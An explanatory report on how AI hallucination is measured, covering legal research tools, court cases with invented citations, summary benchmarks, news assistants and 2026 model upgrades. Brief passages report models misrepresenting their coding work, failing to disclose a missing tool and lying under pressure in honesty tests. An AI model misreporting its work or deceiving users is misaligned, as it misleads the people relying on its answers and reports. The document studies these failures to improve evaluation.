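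The table shows the results for Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The last column excludes incomplete answers and can be calculated from the other three.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

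All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database. But direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only by leaving most questions without a complete answer. It searches articles by the company's own lawyers, not court decisions, which limits what it can answer.

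Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain mistakes. If every word carried the same risk of error, Lexis+ AI's rate of 21% would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. Length could therefore explain less than half of the gap between the two tools.

The tools usually cited real cases but described them incorrectly. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a matter of federal law. Lexis+ AI presented a California ruling as good law while citing the case that had overturned it. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI cited a real opinion by someone else.

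Better search would fix only some of these errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found relevant documents. For example, it attributed a defendant's statement to the court.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, as the legal journalist Steven Lerner reported. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim about the Westlaw tool without making clear that they hadn't tested it.

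The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to that tool. The company granted access after they published their first results. In the new test, the Westlaw tool answered accurately about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, then argued in a post for Thomson Reuters that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He reported about 90% accuracy in the company's own tests, where two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. Outsiders can't check that figure because the post doesn't list the test questions or define accuracy. LexisNexis also told Lerner that its internal research showed a lower hallucination rate.

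Magesh and colleagues anticipated this objection. They concede that their results don't estimate hallucination rates in everyday use, since only the vendors know what customers ask. They chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, as the marketing implied, and a rate well above zero is enough to show that it had not. Unusual questions don't explain the result either, because the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and their hallucination rates stayed high on general legal research.

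The dispute is partly about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis's claim could be true if it meant only that each link leads to a real document. By that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, would never hallucinate, even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

These results describe products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis has since replaced the version in the study. The journal article that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025 gives the same headline rates, so it isn't evidence about newer tools. HalluHard covers later models, and GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5 on its legal questions. However, its questions and marking differ from those in both earlier studies, so its rates aren't directly comparable with theirs. Dahl and colleagues released a public set of their questions and answers, which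 would allow a direct comparison between GPT-4 and a current model, as long as the current model hadn't learned the answers in training.

### Court decisions about invented material

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions from many countries that involve material invented by AI. It includes only decisions that discuss the AI use more than in passing. In most of them, the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, but in a few, nobody confirmed that AI was used.

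The table combines counts from Charlotin's own page, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and the legal-data company Vaquill.

| Date | Decisions in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

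The United States accounted for 1,492 of the October entries. By Vaquill's count, 885 of these involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with another 361 by October 2026.

The number of US lawyer entries in Charlotin's database rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. Worse models can't explain most of the increase, because GPT-4 was already wrong on 58% of Dahl and colleagues' questions and an error rate can't go above 100%. More people may be using AI for legal work, opponents and judges may be checking citations more often, courts may be writing about more of the fakes they find, and Charlotin may be hearing about more of these decisions.

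Wider use of AI very likely explains part of the rise in invented court cases. A November 2026 notice from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. As with invented references in published papers, wider use can raise the count even if models improve.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains much of the rise, because it would expect people to have found more cases from 2023 and 2024 as well. But the database records decisions, not filings. If nobody checked a citation in 2023, the court had no reason to write about it, and few people will go back to a closed case to look. Better detection can therefore raise the count for 2025 without raising the count for 2023.

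For the same reasons, the steady pace since December 2025 doesn't show that models have stopped getting worse or started getting better. Courts may write less about a familiar problem, and Charlotin may be able to process only so many decisions. The count also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors or how many errors went unnoticed.

The entries seldom identify the model, either. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries name a tool. ChatGPT was the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers. In *Farris*, an April 2026 US appeals court case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

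Some filings misrepresent real cases. For *Munir*, a UK immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin's database lists one invented authority and four real ones that a lawyer misrepresented. It records the use of AI as implied and the outcome as a referral to the lawyer's professional regulator. Checking whether each authority existed would have exposed only the invented one. Courts probably miss misrepresented cases more often than invented ones, so the database is likely to undercount them.

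## Errors in summaries of supplied documents

The legal research tools often found the right case but described it wrongly. A simpler way to study this kind of error is to give a model one document, ask for a summary, and check whether the document supports it. The model doesn't have to search or recall any facts.

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has run a public leaderboard of this kind since 2023. Its results page, *Hallucination Leaderboard*, explains why Vectara chose summaries. A program that could spot false statements without a source to check them against would itself have to solve the hallucination problem. Many chatbots also work by summarising search results, so the test resembles a common use.

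### How Vectara marks a summary

Vectara tells each model to summarize a passage in under a fifth of its length, using only information in the passage and inferring nothing. A classifier called HHEM then compares the summary with the passage and scores it from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do. Vectara excludes refusals from this rate and reports them separately.

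HHEM's only function is to score texts in this way. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* argues that a language model used as the judge would be slow and expensive, and might share the blind spots of the models it evaluates.

The classifier measures only whether the passage supports the summary, so a summary that leaves out the passage's main point can still get a perfect score. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as one hallucinated summary, whether it contains one wrong date or five invented events. A true statement that the model adds from its own knowledge should also count as a hallucination.

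HHEM also makes mistakes, and these matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose it flags 80% of summaries that contain hallucinations and 1% of those that don't. A model that hallucinates in 1% of its summaries would get a measured rate of 1.8%. If a new version halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 1.4%, and most of the flagged summaries would contain no hallucinations.

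### Two sets of articles

On 1 November 2023, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* reported hallucination rates of 3.0% for GPT-4 and 3.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, based on its original set of about 1,000 short documents and the HHEM-1.0 classifier. By April 2025, it had replaced that classifier with HHEM-2.1, so a change in a model's rate between those dates could be due to the new classifier.

By late 2025 the best models had similarly low error rates. GPT-5 made errors in 1.4% of summaries, or about 14 in 1,000. With so few errors, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from roughly 0.7% to 2.1%, a range too wide to rank the leading models.

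Vectara then built a new set of more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on ten subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as one explaining how the states of certain pins on an electronic device determine the order in which it tries boot methods. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

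GPT-5's rate on the new set was 15.1%, almost eleven times its old one, though the model hadn't become worse. Longer articles allow longer summaries, which are more likely to include an unsupported claim. But if each claim had the same independent risk of error as before, length alone would explain the increase only if GPT-5's summaries contained about twelve times as many claims. The difficulty of the articles probably explains much of the rest. Vectara found higher rates for complex articles and, generally, for longer ones. Vectara also changed the prompt slightly.

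Comparing an older model's rate on the first set with a newer model's rate on the second would therefore wrongly suggest a large decline.

### Do reasoning models summarise less faithfully?

Reasoning models seemed to do poorly in the first results on the new set. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a hallucination rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b all had rates above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

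One explanation is that reasoning models add inferences. Suppose an article reports that a bookshop's sales fell the year after a rival opened across the street. A model that reasons at length about the passage may infer that the rival caused the fall and include this in the summary. The conclusion is plausible, but the article doesn't state it, and Vectara's prompt forbids inference.

The leaderboard can't confirm this, because HHEM doesn't record whether an unsupported claim was an inference, a misreading or an outside fact. The models also differ in much more than reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a closer comparison, since DeepSeek built R1 by further training the pretrained version of V3. Vectara reported that R1 hallucinated more than V3, but the two also differ in other parts of their post-training. A proper test would run one model with its reasoning on and off, and compare summaries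 of the same length.

Some later reasoning models have scored below 10% on the new articles. So even if long reasoning tends to make summaries less faithful, developers can apparently offset much of the effect. Reasoning models also varied widely in how many false answers they gave when answering from memory.

### The FACTS suite

Google's FACTS suite gives a different picture of the same generation of models. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine four tests:

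- **Grounding** asks for a long answer based only on a supplied document.
- **Multimodal** has about 1,500 questions about images. An answer must include the essential facts and contradict nothing in the image or the marking guide.
- **Parametric** has 2,104 short questions that models answer from memory. The researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed.
- **Search** has 1,884 questions, many of which require several steps, and gives every model the same search engine.

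The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four accuracies.

The grounding test is the closest to Vectara's, but it covers more than summaries. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 1,719 prompts, which people wrote about documents averaging 2,500 tokens. In one, a user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for the people who do that job now.

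A single unsupported claim makes the whole response fail. A model could avoid unsupported claims by writing almost nothing, so the judges also fail responses that don't properly address the request. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. A reply that it is clean and renewable but has some challenges would be faithful to the document but nearly useless. Vectara's leaderboard has no such check, so a very vague summary could score well on it.

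The table compares successive models on the second version of the grounding test, from December 2025. Higher scores are better.

| Older model → newer model | Grounding | Change | Overall FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 → GPT-5 | 36.2 → 69.6 | +33.4 | 52.0 → 61.8 |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 69.6 → 50.0 | −19.6 | 61.8 → 49.4 |
| o4-mini → GPT-5 mini | 29.3 → 58.3 | +29.0 | 37.6 → 45.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | 54.8 → 62.1 | +7.3 | 46.5 → 51.3 |
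| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1 → 61.8 | +5.7 | 42.8 → 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 → 69.0 | −5.2 | 62.1 → 68.8 |

Four of the six upgrades improved grounding. Gemini 3 Pro's grounding score fell although its overall score rose, and the drop is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. GPT-5.1's much larger drop is harder to explain. It also scored 13 points below GPT-5 on questions answered from memory and 15 points below on search, so it may have run with less reasoning.

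These results don't show that reasoning consistently harms faithfulness. The reasoning model o3 scored 9 points below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, but two other reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 24 and 29 points above it.

GPT-5 ranked third of 15 models on FACTS grounding but had a poor hallucination rate on Vectara's new set. The tests' different instructions may partly explain this. Users in FACTS often want an explanation or a comparison, which takes some inference, while Vectara's prompt rules inference out. A tendency to draw conclusions from a text could therefore help a model on FACTS and hurt it on Vectara's test.

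### How far to trust the FACTS judges

Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade the grounding test. Cheng and colleagues compared their grades with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people rated 252 as supported and 68 as unsupported. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses wrongly failed | Agreement with people |
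|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |

A program that marked every response as supported would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either judge, but it would have caught no errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported responses.

If the judges made mistakes at these rates on every model's answers, they would pass about 78% of supported responses and 42% of unsupported ones. A perfectly faithful model would score only 78, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2 would be close to the maximum. A 10-point increase in the share of responses that are actually supported would raise the score by less than 4 points.

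The judges' error rates clearly aren't the same for every model, though. o3 scored 36.2, lower than the 42 it would get if all its answers were unsupported. Either the judges are stricter with some models' writing, or they failed many of o3's answers for not addressing the request. In both cases, 100 minus the grounding score is a poor estimate of how often a model misrepresents a document. Marking errors alone probably can't explain the 33-point gap between o3 and GPT-5, but they might explain the 5-point gap between the two Gemini models.

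The choice of judges may also favour the companies that made them. Google and OpenAI models took the top four places on grounding, and the two judges came second and third. Cheng and colleagues use two judges because models tend to favour their own output, but that doesn't protect Anthropic or xAI, since neither made a judge. The first version of the test, by Jacovi and colleagues, had three judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

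### News answers from products in use

The Vectara and FACTS benchmarks give the model the right document, but an assistant that answers a question about the news has to find one first, choose between sources and notice when a report is out of date.

For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (February 2025), the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. BBC journalists reviewed the answers and found significant problems in 51% of them. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or didn't appear in the article. Gemini's errors included the false claim that the UK's National Health Service doesn't recommend vaping as a way to quit smoking.

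The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC for a larger study. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants, working in 14 languages.

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
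| Serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem, including invented details and outdated information | 20% |

The 20% figure is the closest to a hallucination rate, because the 45% figure also includes answers that were accurate but badly sourced, or that lacked context or presented opinion as fact. Gemini had significant problems, mostly with sourcing, in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other assistant. Gemini models still took three of the top four places on the FACTS grounding test, so a model can stay close to a document it is given even when the product that uses it attributes claims badly.

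The second round added many broadcasters and languages, so the fall from 51% to 45% doesn't measure progress. The BBC's own results are a better guide, and they improved between the two rounds, though errors remained common. But they reflect the performance of products rather than models alone. A company can change an assistant's search system, its instructions or its access to a publisher's site without changing the model, and any of these changes could make its news answers better or worse.

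## How the choice of measure changes the trend

Changing a test can make it seem that the models have changed. When Vectara replaced the short documents in its test with longer and harder ones, GPT-5's hallucination rate rose almost elevenfold, though GPT-5 hadn't become worse. Even on a single test, a newer model can improve by one measure and get worse by another.

### Four upgrades from 2026

The AA-Omniscience results below come from Artificial Analysis, with those for the two Claude models taken from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The Grok results come from the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). DeepSearchQA is a set of questions that require several steps of web search.

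| Upgrade | Measure | Older model | Newer model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience accuracy | 57–61% | 61–65% | Better |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Omniscience hallucination rate | 92% | 51% | Better |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Errors in conversations that users had flagged | – | Substantially fewer | Better |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 4 Argon | AA-Omniscience accuracy | 55% | up to 49% | Unclear |
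| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 4 Argon | Omniscience hallucination rate | about 49% | 4% | Better |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Omniscience Index | – | 7 points higher | Better |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Omniscience hallucination rate | 36% | 50% | Worse |
| Grok 4.5 → Grok 4.6 | Hallucination rate on SpaceXAI's own test | 0.98% | 1.7% | Worse |
| Grok 4.5 → Grok 4.6 | DeepSearchQA accuracy | 85.3% | 81.6% | Worse |

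Astra did better than Sol on every measure here. OpenAI also gave both models tasks that needed a search tool but made the tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message about ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks designed to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate is an estimate based on its accuracy of 55% and its index of 33 on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in April 2026. With those scores, it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or 49% of those it didn't get right. Argon's results come from the newer version of the test, so the accuracy figures for the two Gemini models aren't directly comparable.

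Opus 5's results depend most on the choice of measure. If the 7-point gain refers to the Omniscience Index, Opus 5 answered about 9 or 10 more questions in every 100 correctly than Opus 4.8 did, and 2 or 3 more incorrectly. So Opus 5 is better by accuracy, by the index and, slightly, by the error rate among attempts, but worse by the hallucination rate and by the share of all questions answered incorrectly.

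SpaceXAI's test measures how often a response to a request for information contains an unsupported or invented claim. The model card doesn't give the number of requests. With 1,000 requests, the two rates would mean about 10 bad responses from Grok 4.5 and 17 from Grok 4.6, and chance could plausibly explain the difference. With 5,000, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But Grok 4.6 also did worse on a test of whether a model misreports its beliefs under pressure to lie. Its dishonesty rate was 1.9%, compared with 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.6 did better on SpaceXAI's internal engineering tasks, scoring 61.1% compared with 57.1%, so it was more capable at some work without being more truthful.

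### The August 2026 change of grader

On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience, because Luna's judgments had agreed closely with people's. It also made Luna the grader for two other benchmarks. It described the effect as small, with most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changing by less than a point.

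The effect on hallucination rates may have been much larger. Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50% at its launch in July. On 18 August, Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard gave it an accuracy of 61% and an index of 37, which means it answered about 24% of all questions wrongly. That is roughly 61% of the questions it didn't get right, although the rate could be between 58% and 65% because the published figures are rounded.

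The 11-point rise is too large to be due to chance, because Opus 5 failed to answer about 2,300 of the 6,000 questions correctly, enough to measure its hallucination rate to within about 2 points. A different reasoning setting also probably isn't the cause, because Opus 5's August results at the next-highest setting imply almost the same rate. The new grader is the most likely explanation, although the announcement doesn't give its effect on any model's hallucination rate.

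A small change in grading could cause such a rise. If the grader marked 4 more responses in every 100 as incorrect instead of partly correct or not attempted, Opus 5's hallucination rate would rise by about 10 points, because the denominator includes only the 39 responses in 100 that were not correct. For a model with an accuracy of 20%, the same change would add only 5 points. The measure therefore becomes more sensitive to borderline marking as models become more accurate.

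The hallucination rate had a weight of 4% in the Intelligence Index at the time, so an 11-point rise would lower a model's index score by only about 0.4 points. A company can accurately report that a new grader hardly affects its overall ranking, even when it changes one component enough to reverse a trend.

In the July figures, which used the old grader, Opus 5's rate was 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's. Comparing Opus 4.8's 36% from before the grader changed with Opus 5's 61% from afterward would make the increase look like 25 points.

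Researchers sometimes change the grader and the questions together. Haas and colleagues revised SimpleQA's grading prompt when they built SimpleQA Verified, so a model's scores on the two tests can differ because of the questions, the grading or both.

### Removing the questions that models find easy

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on it because of this change, not because they got worse.

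The change doesn't affect all the measures equally. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, and the testers then remove 20 that it got right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Omniscience Index | Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 35 | 62.5% |
| After | 40 | 25 | 15 | 50% | 19 | 62.5% |

Accuracy falls by 10 points and the index by 16, but the hallucination rate stays the same because correct answers don't enter into it.

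If Gemini 3.1 Pro always answered a particular 12% of the old questions correctly, removing those questions would have lowered its accuracy from 55% to 49%. Argon, the newer Gemini model, scored at most 49%, so it may know as much as its predecessor, or more. The fall in the hallucination rate from 49% to 4% is much better evidence that the model changed, because removing easy questions can't produce it.

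Artificial Analysis' other changes to the questions can affect the hallucination rate, though. Claude Fable 5.1's estimated rate was 73% on the old version and 69% on the new one, which suggests the effect is small next to Argon's 45-point improvement. Fable's index rose from 43 to 46, although most models' scores fell. Corrected answer keys may have helped it, because errors in a key lower the most knowledgeable models' scores the most.

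### Tests built from an older model's mistakes

A test like OpenAI's, built from errors that users flagged in earlier models, can make a new model look better than the old ones even if it isn't.

In a small simulation with expected counts, two models answer the same 10,000 questions. Each model lacks the answer to 60% of the 1,000 hard questions and 5% of the 9,000 easy ones. The same questions are hard for both models, but within each group, which answers one model lacks is independent of which the other lacks. Each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Each gets 600 hard questions and 450 easy ones wrong, or 10.5% of the total.

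On a test built from the 1,050 questions that the older model got wrong, the newer model gets about 382 wrong, because it lacks the answer to 60% of the 600 hard questions and 5% of the 450 easy ones.

| Questions in the test | Older model's error rate | Newer model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Those the older model got wrong | 100% | 36% |
| Those the newer model got wrong | 36% | 100% |
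| Those a third, equally good model got wrong | 36% | 36% |

The newer model seems to have eliminated almost two-thirds of the errors, although it is exactly as reliable as the older one. It could seem better even if it were less reliable. If it got 80% of the hard questions and 8% of the easy ones wrong, its true error rate would be 15.2%, but its error rate on the questions the older model got wrong would be only 49%.

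Running the older model again reduces the bias only if its mistakes vary between attempts. If the mistakes were pure chance, the model would also score 36% the second time, and the comparison would be fair. If they come from gaps in its knowledge, it will repeat them. Real models make both kinds of mistake, so the bias lies between these extremes.

OpenAI gathered its conversations from users of "prior models" but did not name the models. If many of the users were talking to Sol, the test would favour Astra. If they were all using older models, the test would be closer to the last row of the table, though Sol might still share more of those models' mistakes than Astra does. The measure of whether a model repeats the flagged error is especially prone to this bias, because an earlier model made every error on the list.

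OpenAI describes the same effect elsewhere in the system card, for a set of prompts designed to get round models' safety training. It attributes the weaker results of GPT-5.5 and Sol partly to the prompts having targeted earlier models. It doesn't say this about factual errors. Still, Astra also improved by a large margin on AA-Omniscience, whose questions didn't come from Sol's mistakes. This suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation for Astra's better results on flagged conversations.

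Selection has changed a published trend before, when TruthfulQA's filter turned a slight improvement between the two largest GPT-3 models into a decline.

### Reasoning effort, search and substitute models

AA-Omniscience scores change little between the highest reasoning settings. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in September, Astra had an index of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the more expensive "xhigh". Opus 5's index in August was 37 at maximum effort and 35 one step below.

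Effort matters more on other tests, such as HalluHard's legal questions and OpenAI's flagged conversations. How much a newer model improves on an older one can therefore depend on the effort setting used in the comparison.

Two models run at the same setting name can use very different numbers of tokens, because developers define their own settings. Artificial Analysis found that, across the Intelligence Index, Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task at "max" and Fable 5.1 used 78,000, although their overall scores were the same. Comparing models at the same number of tokens could give a different ranking from comparing them at the same setting name.

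Web access greatly reduces errors on some tests, as it did for GPT-5's biographies, but it also changes what a test measures. SpaceXAI's hallucination test uses a separate grader to check claims against retrieved or known facts, and the company presents it alongside its tests of search-supported answers. Grok 4.6's 1.7% on this test can therefore hardly be compared with a rate from AA-Omniscience.

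Some results also come from more than one model. Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, which answers when the main model doesn't, and ran Fable 5.1 with a default fallback. Between August and September, Fable's accuracy rose from 65% to 67% while its index stayed at 43. These figures imply that its hallucination rate rose from about 63% to 73%, but because they are rounded, the actual increase could be much smaller or larger.

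The change of fallback probably doesn't explain a 10-point rise. Opus 4.8's own rate was 36%, at least under the old grader. If Fable 5's rate alone were 73%, Opus 4.8 would have to account for about 27% of the questions that the pair missed to bring the combined rate down to 63%. A fallback that rarely operates can't have an effect that large. Ruling out this explanation would require knowing how many answers came from each model.

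### Questions that developers can train on

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it released a sample of 600 questions, a tenth of the total, so that developers could test their own models. Training on all 600 could raise a model's accuracy on the full test from, say, 60% to as much as 64%. That 4-point gain would be as large as Astra's reported lead over Sol, although there is no evidence that OpenAI trained on those questions.

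The hallucination rate would be a poor way to detect whether a model had learned the answers to the public questions. If those questions were typical of the whole set, learning their answers would reduce wrong answers and abstentions in the same proportion, so the rate wouldn't change. Comparing accuracy on public and private questions, as Artificial Analysis did for version 1.1, would show a 40-point gap. This check isn't possible on SimpleQA or TruthfulQA, which have no large private portion.

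OpenAI built some of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions after Astra had finished training, which avoids part of this problem. Astra could not have learned those questions in training, but a developer can still train a model for the general type of situation, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 with missing images and broken tools.

### What the ten cases have in common

Models' knowledge generally increased. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% in the first results to 67% by September 2026, on the same questions. A change of grader could account for only a few of those 28 points. In Li's study, models of the same size hardly improved at recalling obscure facts from one year to the next, so much of the increase probably came from larger models.

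The tendency to guess followed neither model size nor release date. Larger and more heavily tuned models guessed more in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study, but small models such as o4-mini could also guess almost constantly. Google's models went from guessing often to guessing very little within a year, while OpenAI's alternated between guessing more and guessing less.

Training strongly affected confidence and abstention. OpenAI's post-training made GPT-4 much worse calibrated on MMLU, while Damani and colleagues' modified reward almost eliminated another model's calibration error on HotpotQA. Neither result required the model to learn new facts. A developer can change how readily a model answers much faster than it can change what the model knows, so swings in confidence and abstention between versions may be large.

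The cases differ most in which errors remained after models improved. In short answers from memory, the main failure was guessing. With search, models invented fewer sources but still misdescribed real ones, and products for lawyers had the same weakness. In long answers, the error rate per claim could fall while the share of answers containing an error hardly changed. Counts of fake references in papers and fake cases in court decisions rose, but they aren't error rates, so they don't measure the same trend as the test results.

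### What a fair comparison requires

To compare two generations fairly, researchers need to do the following:

1. Give both models the same questions and mark all the answers with the same grader, including new marks for the older model's answers if the grader changes.
2. Choose the questions without using either model's mistakes, or use equal numbers of mistakes from both.
3. Keep most of the questions private, and report public and private results separately.
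4. Match the tools, and compare the models at several levels of effort with their token use or cost. If a fallback model answers any questions, report how many.
5. State in the prompt how much a wrong answer costs, so that differences in guessing don't come from different readings of the instructions.
6. Publish the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and declined answers, from which readers can calculate any of the ratios. For long answers, publish the number of claims and the share of answers with an error as well.
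7. Have people check a sample of the grader's decisions for each model separately, because a grader that is accurate on average may be stricter with one model's style.

Comparing two models' calibration also requires measuring confidence the same way in both and reporting a Brier score or AUROC alongside the expected calibration error. Otherwise, a gain in accuracy can be mistaken for an improvement in how well confidence tracks correctness.

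Of the four upgrades, the comparison of Sol with Astra on AA-Omniscience comes closest to meeting these conditions. Both rates were measured at maximum effort on the same version of the test, but the prompt didn't state the penalty. The two Gemini models were tested on different questions, and SpaceXAI built and ran its own test.

As error rates fall, detecting the same proportional drop takes more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in error rate from 50% to 40% at the usual significance level, researchers need about 400 questions for each model. For a drop from 5% to 4%, they need about 6,700. Using the same questions for both models reduces these numbers because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Even so, a test with a few hundred questions can't reliably rank two models that are each wrong a few percent of the time.
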